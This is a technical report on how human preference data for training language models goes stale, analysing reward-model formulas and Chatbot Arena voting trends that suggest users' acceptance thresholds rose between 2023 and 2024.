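# How preference data for language models goes out of date as users' standards change

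## What does it mean for preference data to be out of date?

Preference data consist of prompts, language models' answers to them, and people's judgments of those answers. Developers of chat assistants use these data late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to steer it towards answers that people find useful. They usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the judgments as a stand-in for a goal that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

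Preference data can go out of date in three ways. After it is collected, people may begin to ask different things, models may begin to answer differently, or people may begin to judge the same answers by a different standard. These changes make old judgments less useful in different ways. Old datasets stay in use partly because new ones are expensive. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and adds that many newcomers rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of fresh human judgments. A judgment made in 2023 can therefore still shape an assistant in 2026.

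### How judgments become training data

A basic preference record contains a prompt, two answers and a judgment of which answer is better. The judgment may come from a paid annotator following long written instructions, or from an ordinary user when a chat product shows two answers side by side. Developers ask for judgments because, as Lambert argues, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Annotators often mark a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but before training, developers usually keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

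A judgment of which of two answers is better is a relative label. The preferred answer may still be bad, since the annotator may have picked the less wrong of two wrong answers. An absolute label is a judgment of one answer, or of both together, against a standard the annotator has in mind, such as a thumbs-up, a score or the verdict "both are bad". *Lecture 8*, Lambert's slides for the same textbook, illustrates the two kinds of label with a question about the capital of France. An annotator who sees a single one-sentence answer gives it 4 out of 5. An annotator who sees the bare word "Paris." beside a longer answer with some history picks the longer one. The score of 4 depends on what the annotator thinks a 5 would look like, whereas the annotator can choose between the two answers just by comparing them.

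Some platforms collect both kinds at once. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, a voter can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe rejection using an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach for a voter to call it acceptable. A voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one.

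### From judgments to a reward model

Training a language model by trial and error takes more judgments than people could supply, so developers fit a reward model, a model trained on a preference dataset to score answers as the judges would. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

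Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a judge prefers a. The rewards r(a) and r(b) are the answers' scores, each a single number. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for a gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The score also depends on the prompt x, so the full notation is r(x, a).

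To build a reward model, developers typically take a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs one number, the score r. They train it to minimize the total of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs, a loss that is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A reward model trained only on relative labels can therefore rank answers, but its scale has no fixed point above which an answer is acceptable.

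In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength β the developer sets, keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to write an answer's reward in terms of the language model that best balances reward against this penalty. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under that model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, so direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for r and trains the language model on the preference pairs without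 a separate reward model.

None of these formulas accounts for when a preference was recorded, so a pair from 2023 counts as much as a pair from last week. If the two conflict, the fitting procedure treats the conflict as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, call this the assumption that preferences are stationary and propose a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on time.

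### What can change with time

Research on data streams offers a way to take the problem apart. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write the distribution of data at time t as a product: how often each input occurs, times the probability of each label given the input. In preference data the input is a prompt with two answers, so it divides once more:

P_t(x, a, b, y) = P_t(x) × P_t(a, b | x) × P_t(y | x, a, b)

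P_t(x) is the distribution of prompts x at time t. P_t(a, b | x) is the distribution of answer pairs (a, b) that models produce for prompt x. P_t(y | x, a, b) is the probability that a judge who sees x, a and b gives the label y, such as "a is better".

The prompts, the answers and the labels can each change as a dataset ages. Covariate shift is a change in the prompts or answers while the same prompt and answers would still be judged the same way. The strict definition in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) requires the label probabilities to stay exactly the same. The general term for a change in the label probabilities is concept shift, as in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). For preference data, it is called preference drift, which means a change over time in the label that the same prompt and answers receive. Changes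 in what people ask or how models answer, however large, are not preference drift.

The label probability is an average over judges, so it can change because individual judges have changed their minds or because the pool now holds different people. The second case is a composition change, which is a change in who judges or what they ask that moves the average judgment although no individual's judgment has changed. Changes in what people ask can affect summary figures, as when an assistant's share of thumbs-up falls because users bring harder questions. Son and colleagues list new demographics among the causes of preference drift, so they use the term for changes in the average over the pool. This report uses it only when individual judges have changed their minds, because the two kinds of change need different remedies.

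There is a mathematical reason to treat covariate shift separately from both. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to a weighted average of the gaps between the judges' true label probabilities and the model's predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up for comparison. Old prompts and answers therefore distort the weights, whereas old label probabilities give the model the wrong target. If some set of scores can reproduce every label probability exactly, then with unlimited data the weights do not matter for any pair that the dataset covers. Real reward models cannot match every probability exactly, so a dataset full of old questions will lead them to fit those questions at the expense of current ones.

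"Stale data" has a different meaning in asynchronous reinforcement learning, where some machines generate answers while others update the model. There, it refers to answers from a copy of the model that may be a few updates older than the one in training. This lag would occur even if people's preferences never changed, and removing it doesn't bring an old preference dataset up to date. Even an answer from the newest copy can be scored by a reward model fitted to judgments from 2023.

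### One comparison from 2023

In an invented example, somebody asked an assistant in 2023 why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer was two sentences long, and the other spent five paragraphs on the chemistry, the weather and the differences between species. Of 100 judges, 70 preferred the long answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85 in its favour. The dataset records that the long answer beat the short one.

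Suppose users start asking for different things, with fewer questions about leaves and more requests to fix a program or shorten a letter. Anyone who does ask about leaves would still prefer the long answer, so the label is still correct but less relevant. The risk is that, after training on many such pairs, the reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher in general, even for requests that need only two lines.

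Better models have a similar effect. By 2026 both of the old answers may look poor beside what an assistant now writes, but the long one is still better than the short one, so the 2023 label remains correct here too. But developers now need guidance on choosing between two good answers, which may differ in accuracy or tone and hardly at all in length. The old pair offers little of that, so they prefer what Lambert calls "on-policy" preference data, meaning answers from the current family of models.

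An early experiment gives some idea of how much the two kinds of covariate shift affect a reward model. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model on a dataset of English summaries, with the prompts, the answers or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. The model agreed with the human choice on 72.3% of the original pairs, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated answers and 64.4% with both. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points with translated answers, but fell to 10.8 with translated prompts. Translation is a crude substitute for three years of better models, and a bad translation can make an answer worse as well as unfamiliar, so these figures are not reliable estimates of the effects of real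 shifts. Unfamiliar answers plausibly matter more than unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence here comes from one small model.

Shifts in prompts and answers also affect models trained with DPO. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports separate tests of the two shifts. For prompts, the training data were summaries of Reddit posts and the test data were summaries of news articles, with the same annotators for both. For answers, newer language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 judged them. In both tests, the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model ranked answers less accurately than a separate reward model did.

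A change in the pool of judges is harder to classify. Suppose that in 2023 80% of judges were casual users and the rest were professionals. If 80% of the casual users and 30% of the professionals preferred the long answer, its overall support was 70%. If professionals later make up 70% of the pool, support drops to 45% and the fitted reward gap changes sign, from 0.85 to about −0.20, although nobody has changed their mind. The old label is still accurate for the people who gave it, but it no longer predicts what the current pool prefers. A developer who recorded each judge's group could correct this by reweighting the groups, without collecting new judgments.

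An old label becomes wrong about the people who gave it only when those people would now judge differently. For example, a judge who chose a five-paragraph answer over a two-sentence one in 2023 now finds the longer answer padded and picks the shorter one. Reweighting the old data by prompt, answer or group can't recover this new judgment, so someone has to ask again. In a milder case, the judge still prefers the longer answer but no longer thinks it is good enough. A thumbs-up from 2023 is then out of date, even though the comparison between the two answers still holds.

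One reversed choice is weak evidence of such a change, because people contradict themselves within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked just over 400 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual answer an average of 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the considerations in a case conflicted. The rate may well differ for chat answers. But the label probability already includes some such inconsistency, so a judge who picks the long answer seven times in ten in both years has not drifted, even if the two recorded labels disagree. However, the study found that models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less as the time between sessions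 grew, so some of the inconsistency may not be noise.

In real data, these changes happen together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of how reward models carry over from one preference dataset to another, describes each dataset as having its own prompts, response styles and annotation protocol. If a reward model from 2023 does badly on judgments from 2026, the drop alone doesn't show whether people's standards have changed. To find out, researchers have to follow the same judges over time and keep the answers fixed, or at least the models that wrote them. Chen and colleagues did this on Chatbot Arena with the models fixed, and report that standards did change.

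## Have users' standards changed?

Users' standards have changed on one large public website, Chatbot Arena. Between May 2023 and August 2024, visitors became increasingly likely to reject both answers from the same two unchanged models. However, visitors who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January 2024. The evidence for a rising standard therefore concerns absolute labels, and it comes mainly from one study, Chen and colleagues' analysis of 1,260,967 votes.

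### Harsher votes on the same models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and can reject both answers by voting "both are bad". The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so voters can't mark a model down for its reputation. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site at the time, published a log of about 1.8 million votes. Each record gives the two models, the vote, the time, a code for the voter, the length of the prompt and answers, and some tags describing the prompt. The log does not include the text of prompts or answers.

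Chen and colleagues kept only the votes that compared two frozen models, meaning versions that do not change. They counted 106 models as frozen. Of these, 33 are dated snapshots that vendors publish as fixed, such as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 73 are models whose developers released a single set of weights for anyone to download. They excluded 23 model names because the developer could have swapped in a newer model under the same name. The remaining votes cover 2,231 different pairs of models.

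A plain monthly average of "both are bad" votes would mislead, because the mix of pairs keeps changing. Suppose voters always reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair and 10% of the time for a strong pair. If the weak pair's share of the votes grows from half to three-quarters, the average rises from 20% to 25%, although nobody judges either pair more harshly. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compared each pair only with itself, using a regression with pair fixed effects:

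BothBad_i = α_p + β · m_i + γ · x_i + ε_i

BothBad_i is 1 if vote i rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. The constant α_p, which differs for each pair p, accounts for everything about the two models that stays the same over time, including how often their answers fall short. m_i is the number of months since 1 May 2023, x_i is an optional list of prompt characteristics with coefficients γ, and ε_i is the error term. β is the monthly change in the probability that a vote on the same pair rejects both answers. In the example of the weak and strong pairs, β would be zero.

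In the real data, β was 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. The standard error was 0.18, which gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 for the true slope after accounting for sampling uncertainty. This standard error allows for events that affect all votes in the same week. Without that allowance it would be 0.07, so these events clearly matter.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately, rejections of the same pairs were 6.5 points above their May 2023 level in December 2023 and 17.8 points above it in August 2024. A steady rise of 1.71 points a month would have reached almost 26 points by August 2024. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes concern pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less, so the long trend is estimated from many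 short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs with votes spanning at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

A simpler comparison, without regression, uses the fourteen pairs of models that received at least fifty votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came on average 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. The pairs include two of the better models of 2023, GPT-4's June version and Claude 2.0, as well as small open models.

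Meanwhile, the models on the site improved. Based on their ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Rising standards would explain why better answers did not lead to fewer rejections.

### The same voters or new ones?

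Comparing votes on the same pair at different times doesn't rule out a change in who votes. If enthusiasts tried the site first and sceptics came later, votes on every pair would become harsher even if no individual voter's standards had changed.

To test this, Chen and colleagues took the 24,508 voter codes that appear over at least a month and gave each code its own constant in the regression, so that each voter's votes were compared with their own earlier ones. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month (standard error 0.13). Among codes that voted on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. This second estimate is less precise (standard error 0.68) because only 1,292 codes and 11,642 votes met the condition. If only the pool of voters had changed, neither test would show a rise.

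Voters who arrived later were harsher too. In each code's first recorded vote, the study found that rejections rose by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived (standard error 0.13). Chen and colleagues suggest that later arrivals had already got used to better AI elsewhere. But they may also have been different kinds of people, which would be a composition change, and it's impossible to separate the two explanations using the votes.

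Practice on the site explains a small part of the trend. In any given month, voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than voters with fewer. Controlling for the number of earlier votes reduces the rise within individual voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month, about a fifth.

The weak point of these tests is the voter code, which LMSYS derived from the network address. A regular visitor whose address changes looks like a newcomer, so some of the harsh "first votes" may come from experienced voters. People in an office or household may also share one address, and if a harsher colleague takes over from a milder one, they appear in the log as a single voter becoming harsher. The figure of 1.90 could therefore include part of any change in the pool. Shared addresses alone seem unlikely to explain a rise as large as the one in the full data, but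 the separate estimates do not fully distinguish changed voters from new ones. The codes that lasted a month or more also represent a committed minority, accounting for 6% of all codes and 29% of the votes.

### Prompts, settings and the website

Voters might have rejected more answers because they were asking harder questions. The log has tags for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty. LMSYS had one language model assign the difficulty tags to all prompts by the same criteria, so they are comparable between 2023 and 2024. Controlling for all the tags lowers the slope only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month, and also controlling for the prompt's length and whether the conversation had more than one turn lowers it to 1.57. The slope is still 1.30 on easy, single-turn English prompts, so voters became harsher about simple requests as well.

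But the tags are crude. Two requests to "explain this code" can have identical tags and differ greatly in difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the trend away. The recorded features explain 2% of the variation in votes, and the figure of 36 assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6%. If a complete description could explain 10%, the ratio drops to 2.7. The study therefore rules out a shift towards prompts with harder tags much more firmly than a shift towards harder prompts with the same tags.

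A frozen model can also behave differently if the company running it changes the instructions it receives before each conversation or the permitted length of its answers. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked whether the answer lengths of 40 frozen models stayed stable. Only eight models passed their strict test. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, grew by about 6% a month. For pairs in which both models passed, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month. This rise is clear but about a third smaller than the main estimate, so changes in how companies ran the models may account for some of the trend. The comparison is imprecise because these pairs also cover different models and months.

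The voting page changed 56 times during the study, 11 of them substantially. Estimates that use only the trend between page changes range from 1.03 points a month, counting all 56 changes, to 2.61, counting only the 11 substantial ones. Rejections did not jump more at the substantial changes than at arbitrary dates.

Two larger jumps are harder to explain. Rejections rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o was added to the site in May 2024, and by almost 9 points on 7 August, when daily traffic rose from about 5,800 votes to 7,500. A wave of new visitors might cause such sudden jumps, but people slowly getting used to better answers would not. The August jump doesn't explain most of the trend, since leaving out the final week only lowers the slope to 1.56.

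### What the votes leave open

Chen and colleagues could hold only the models fixed, not the prompts or answers. Even a voter who saw the same pair of models twice may have asked a different question the second time. A change in the judges is the most likely explanation for the overall pattern, but a direct test of preference drift would show people the same prompts and saved answers at intervals, as Chen and colleagues propose.

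The votes also can't show whether the acceptance threshold rose or voters began to notice more faults. In symbols, the study's condition for rejecting both answers is

max(q_a, q_b) < r

where q_a and q_b are the qualities that the voter perceives in the two answers and r is the threshold. Raising r by one unit has exactly the same effect on this vote as lowering both perceived qualities by one unit. The difference matters for old comparisons. A higher threshold leaves the order of the two answers alone, whereas a voter who has learned to spot invented facts may come to prefer the other answer.

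Chen and colleagues favour an explanation from psychology, Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people judge each new thing against a reference level formed by everything similar they have encountered. The theory predicts that this level changes slowly, and the site's random pairings allow a partial test. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on their next vote, which fits the prediction. But the log doesn't record what other AI systems people used. The average rating of the models on the site also rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so any other influence that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well.

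Arena voters are volunteers interested in comparing AI models, and their standards may rise faster than those of people who use one assistant for occasional questions. The data also end in August 2024, before two more years of model releases, and it is unclear from later figures whether the rise continued. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, reports that voters rejected both answers in 18.8% of English-language votes in June to August 2024 and in 11.4% in April to July 2025. These shares are not adjusted for differences between the models in each period, so standards may have stopped rising, or may have kept rising more slowly than the models improved. Far fewer of the questions in the later period were about mathematics.

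### Do people also choose differently?

The additional rejections in Chen and colleagues' data replaced votes for a winner. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. To check whether the remaining choices had changed, Chen and colleagues gave each model a single Bradley-Terry rating for the whole period and counted how often the higher-rated model won, leaving out pairs with nearly equal ratings. It won 66.7% of the time. In 2024 this share changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, that is consistent with a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction, compared with a rise of about 14 points in rejections.

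The stronger model's share fell during 2023, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Few people voted in the months before December, and on a small set of early models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. The evidence for stable choices therefore begins in December 2023.

A steady share can also hide changes in taste. Suppose voters come to prefer shorter answers. The stronger model will then win less often in pairs where it is the wordier one and more often where it is the briefer one. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the overall share stays the same, even though many individual comparisons would now have a different winner. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure can conceal such offsetting changes.

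Style weights would reveal a change of this kind. LMArena, as Chatbot Arena later became known, estimates how much voters favour features such as length and formatting, apart from the strength of the models. In simplified form, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w · (z_A − z_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z_A and z_B describe the style of their answers, and w holds the weight of each style feature. If the weight on length fell over time, voters would be favoring long answers less than before, even when the two models were equally strong.

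LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* plots these weights for votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025 and describes them as having "a fairly stable distribution over time", but its text does not estimate a trend or its uncertainty. A weight that halved every three years would lose only about 6% in those fourteen weeks, which weekly fluctuations could easily hide. On 27 May, LMArena also launched a new interface that let people ask follow-up questions after voting, with the previous winner's answer carried over as context. Some models did noticeably better or worse in these later rounds. The chart makes a sudden change of taste in mid-2025 unlikely, but it can't show whether people in 2025 wanted the same style of answer as people in 2023.

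Caoui's data cover a longer span, with votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025, but the analysis does not test for such a change. In the main model, users' tastes for each kind of prompt and the acceptance threshold are the same in both years. The December 2025 draft states that the results hold when the threshold can vary over time, but the appendix for that check is still empty. Fitting the style weights separately for each summer would be a more useful test than the fourteen-week chart, and both datasets are public.

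### Changes in what people ask

The effect of a change in prompts depends on how much tastes differ from one request to another. To estimate this, Caoui represented each prompt as 3,072 numbers that capture its meaning, then condensed these into the three numbers most informative about voters' choices. The value of each feature of an answer could then vary with those three numbers.

Tables help an answer most when people want facts or practical advice, but they can hurt it in writing tasks. Complex wording helps in mathematics and coding but hurts on most practical questions. Models with higher scores on coding tests do better on technical prompts but appeal less to users on at least half of the prompts about writing, casual conversation or factual information. A few preferences, such as a dislike of tentative phrasing, hold across almost all kinds of prompts.

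Preferences for formatting and tone also vary more between users than between prompts. For an average prompt, Caoui estimates the value of a table at 0.21 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.85 across users. If tastes follow a normal distribution, as the model assumes, about 40% of users would prefer an answer without a table. A change in who votes could therefore reverse the average preference for tables. The estimates for answer length need more caution because longer answers are often more complete, and the model can't fully separate length from completeness.

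The mix of requests on the site changed between the two summers. Among English-language votes, practical guidance grew from 10.1% to 19.0%, while writing fell from 23.3% to 14.1% and mathematics from 11.3% to 4.1%. The average length of answers rose from 563 to 995 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the share containing a table rose from 2% to 10%. The training data for a reward model built on the 2024 votes would have included few tables, and relatively few of the practical questions for which people like tables.

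Use of ChatGPT has moved in a similar direction. Caoui cites a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, which draws on OpenAI's internal data. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to over 70%, and the share of conversations about mathematics or coding fell from 12% to 5.1% between 2024 and 2025. A dataset weighted towards programmers' questions therefore matches ordinary use less well than it once did, even if users' standards have not changed.

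Tags that describe prompts can also go out of date. LMArena's charts show a sharp drop in 2025 in prompts that require a model to follow detailed instructions, largely because LMArena had switched to a different language model for tagging, which applied this tag more sparingly. Most of the drop therefore doesn't reflect a change in users.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that changing prompts undermine old comparisons between models on Chatbot Arena. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50%. Over much the same time, the site stopped showing most of its older models. It had almost stopped collecting votes on 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only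 47 as retired.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model one rating and uses it to predict matches that never took place. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A will usually beat C. That prediction can fail when the first result comes from English essays and the second from Russian coding questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Most of the early matches used the first task and most of the later ones used the second. When D dropped out halfway through, its old losses stayed in the calculation and it missed the later matches, most of which used the task it was good at. The final ranking of the other three models changed as well. Singh and colleagues conclude that, for retired models, "historical pairwise comparisons cease to represent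 present-day performance".

They chose the simulation's win rates and made them differ greatly between tasks, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how serious it is on the real site. Stronger models' share of wins stayed flat in 2024, which suggests that changing prompts did not widely disrupt the rankings in those months, though some models could have risen while others fell. Reweighting old votes by language and task would correct part of the problem, but not for retired models that never answered the kinds of prompt that are now common.

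## Which labels does a rising standard spoil?

If people's acceptance threshold rises, old thumbs-up labels and scores go out of date, but old comparisons still hold. Old comparisons can also become wrong if people change what they value, such as by coming to prefer brevity over detail. Rejections on Chatbot Arena rose in 2024, but there was no trend in how often the stronger model won. This looks more like a higher threshold than a change in what voters value.

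### A higher threshold

Suppose a judge perceives the quality of two answers as 5 and 6, and accepts anything of quality 4 or higher. Both answers get a thumbs-up, and the second wins a direct comparison. A few years later, the same judge accepts only answers of quality 6.5 or higher. Both answers now get a thumbs-down, but the second would still win the comparison.

When users' threshold for approval rises, approval can turn into disapproval but not the reverse, so a thumbs-down from 2023 still holds. A thumbs-up becomes wrong only if the answer's quality lies between the old threshold and the new one. A developer can't identify these labels from a log that records ratings but not the quality of the answers.

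To follow the change into a reward model, write the threshold as τ and let the judge's satisfaction with an answer be its quality minus τ. The Bradley-Terry probability that a beats b is then

σ((q_a − τ) − (q_b − τ)) = σ(q_a − q_b)

The threshold τ cancels when two answers are compared, because it shifts both rewards equally. With qualities of 6 and 5, the better answer wins 73% of the time whether τ is 4 or 6.5. The loss is also unchanged, so the model learns the same thing from it. The threshold can even differ between prompts, because the two answers in a pair share a prompt. If users have become much stricter about code than about recipes, old comparisons between two programs or between two recipes still hold. A higher threshold doesn't affect DPO either.

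A reward model trained only on comparisons can't reflect that users have become stricter, so a developer who shows users only answers above a fixed reward has to reset that cut-off using recent absolute labels.

### Different weights

Now suppose the threshold stays the same but people's taste in length changes. A developer has 80,000 comparisons from 2023 and 20,000 from 2026, and the two answers in each pair differ only in length. The longer answer won 62% of the 2023 comparisons (49,600) and 38% of the 2026 comparisons (7,600), so it won 57,200 of the 100,000 overall, or about 57%.

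A reward model fitted to the pooled data scores the longer answer 0.29 higher than the shorter one. A model fitted to only the old data would score it 0.49 higher, and one fitted to only the new data would score it 0.49 lower. The pooled model therefore still rewards length, even though current judges prefer the shorter answer 62% of the time. The developer would need another 60,000 recent comparisons to make the two scores equal.

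The fit would not reveal the problem, because 57% is the correct label probability for the pooled dataset. The average loss would be 0.683, compared with 0.664 for separate models of the two periods and 0.693 for guessing. Careless annotators could cause the same small increase in loss. The damage would be less severe if old and new pairs looked different, because a flexible reward model could then learn one preference for 2023-style answers and another for 2026-style answers.

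Real answers differ in more than length. A common simplification writes the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's attributes:

r_t(x, a) = w_t · φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of numbers describing answer a to prompt x, such as its accuracy, length and amount of formatting. The list w_t holds the weight that judges give each attribute at time t, and the dot means multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that a beats b is σ(w_t · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b))), so changing one weight changes this probability whenever the two answers differ in that attribute. The threshold can be treated as an attribute that every answer has in equal amount, so it cancels in the subtraction.

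Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 throughout, while the weight on length falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The effect on an old label depends on what else separates the answers:

| Answer a compared with answer b | Chance that a wins, before | Chance that a wins, after |
|---|---|---|
| One unit longer, equally accurate | 62% | 38% |
| One unit longer, slightly less accurate (0.2 units) | 52% | 29% |
| One unit longer, much less accurate (1 unit) | 18% | 8% |
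| Equally long, slightly more accurate (0.2 units) | 60% | 60% |

The majority choice reverses in the first two rows. Labels that compare answers of similar substance are therefore the most likely to become wrong. These comparisons become more common as models improve, because both answers are then usually sound.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Chatbot Arena. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into 52 to 48. The odds were 11.0% higher for the same lead in bold text and 16.8% higher for the same lead in variety of vocabulary. As in Caoui's data, longer responses may have done better partly because they were more complete.

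The average weights depend heavily on which votes are in the data. Among answers shorter than the median, being longer than the competing answer went with 44.6% higher odds of winning the vote, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. If models start writing longer answers, the average weight on length could fall without any change in taste. Bold text went with 15.8% higher odds when people voted after one question, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues did not estimate whether the weights changed over time. Such an estimate would have to separate changes in taste from changes in the answers or conversations.

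It is also hard to tell which weight has changed. On the same votes, the estimate for bold text falls from 20.4% to 11.0% once the model includes length and features of the language, because long answers tend to contain more bold text. If an analysis leaves out length, a growing dislike of long answers could therefore look like a growing dislike of bold text.

### Thumbs, scores and comparisons

Developers collect several kinds of label, and the two changes affect them differently.

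| Label | If the threshold rises | If the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Some thumbs-up become thumbs-down | Either can flip |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Scores fall | Scores can rise or fall |
| "Both are bad" | Old rejections stand, but some old choices and ties become rejections | Can change either way |
| Graded comparison, such as "A much better" | Stands | Direction and margin can change |
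| Forced choice | Stands | Direction can change |

A numerical score depends on several thresholds, one for each step of the scale, and these can move down as well as up. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply over time without a matching rise in quality, so a recent 5 there is weaker evidence of good work than an old 5.

Developers sometimes turn scores into comparisons. Lambert describes a method, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, of pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If the same judge scored both answers on the same day, a stricter standard might lower a 5 and a 4 to a 4 and a 3 without changing their order. But if a 4 from 2023 is paired with a 3 from 2026, the gap may reflect a change in the judges rather than a difference between the answers. A stricter standard may also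 erase the order at the bottom of the scale, where a 2 and a 1 may both become 1.

Graded comparisons depend partly on the annotator's own standard, because the annotator has to decide how big a difference in quality counts as "much better". That boundary may move even if the threshold for an acceptable answer does not. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no middle option, so annotators had to favor one answer. Reducing each judgment to a binary choice before training discards how strongly the annotator preferred one answer over the other, but it also removes this source of drift.

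Ties also depend on a margin. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) covers two ways to give ties their own probability in DPO. In one, the Rao-Kupper model, the chance that a beats b is σ(r(a) − r(b) − α), so a larger α means more ties. The acceptance threshold still cancels. However, on a site with a "both are bad" button, a stricter voter may press it for two equal answers they would once have called a tie.

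### What to do with "both are bad" votes

A developer who trains on comparisons can drop the votes that rejected both answers. Every label left is then relative, but a rising threshold still affects which comparisons remain.

Suppose 1,000 comparisons are split evenly between easy and hard prompts. The stronger model wins 60% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. Voters then become stricter and reject both answers in 300 of the 500 hard comparisons. If the stronger model still wins 80% of the remaining hard comparisons, its overall share falls to 66%, although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues point out that the share stays the same only if the stronger model would have won the lost comparisons at the same rate as the rest. The share stayed flat on Chatbot Arena in 2024, which suggests that the rates were the same or that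 other changes offset the difference.

Even when the share stays the same, the reward model gets fewer examples of the prompts that models handle badly. This loss matters because, as Lambert notes, models can learn from comparisons in which every answer is wrong, as long as one is less wrong. A forced choice would have kept these comparisons in the data.

Counting each rejection of both models as half a win for each keeps those votes, but it lets voters' threshold for rejection affect the ratings. If A wins 60 votes, B wins 20 and voters reject both in another 20, A's score is 70%. If stricter voters give A 45 wins, B 15 and reject both in 40, A's score falls to 65%, although A still wins three-quarters of the votes that pick a winner. Chen and colleagues calculated their model ratings this way and found a correlation of 0.999 with ratings based only on votes that pick a winner. The effect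 on the order of the models was therefore tiny, but the gaps between them could still have shrunk.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use the rejections as information about absolute quality. Their system reads a prompt and outputs a score for each AI model. To fit votes that reject both answers, they imagine a third, "bad" competitor with a fixed score of zero. If the two real models have scores β_A and β_B, the probability that a voter rejects both is

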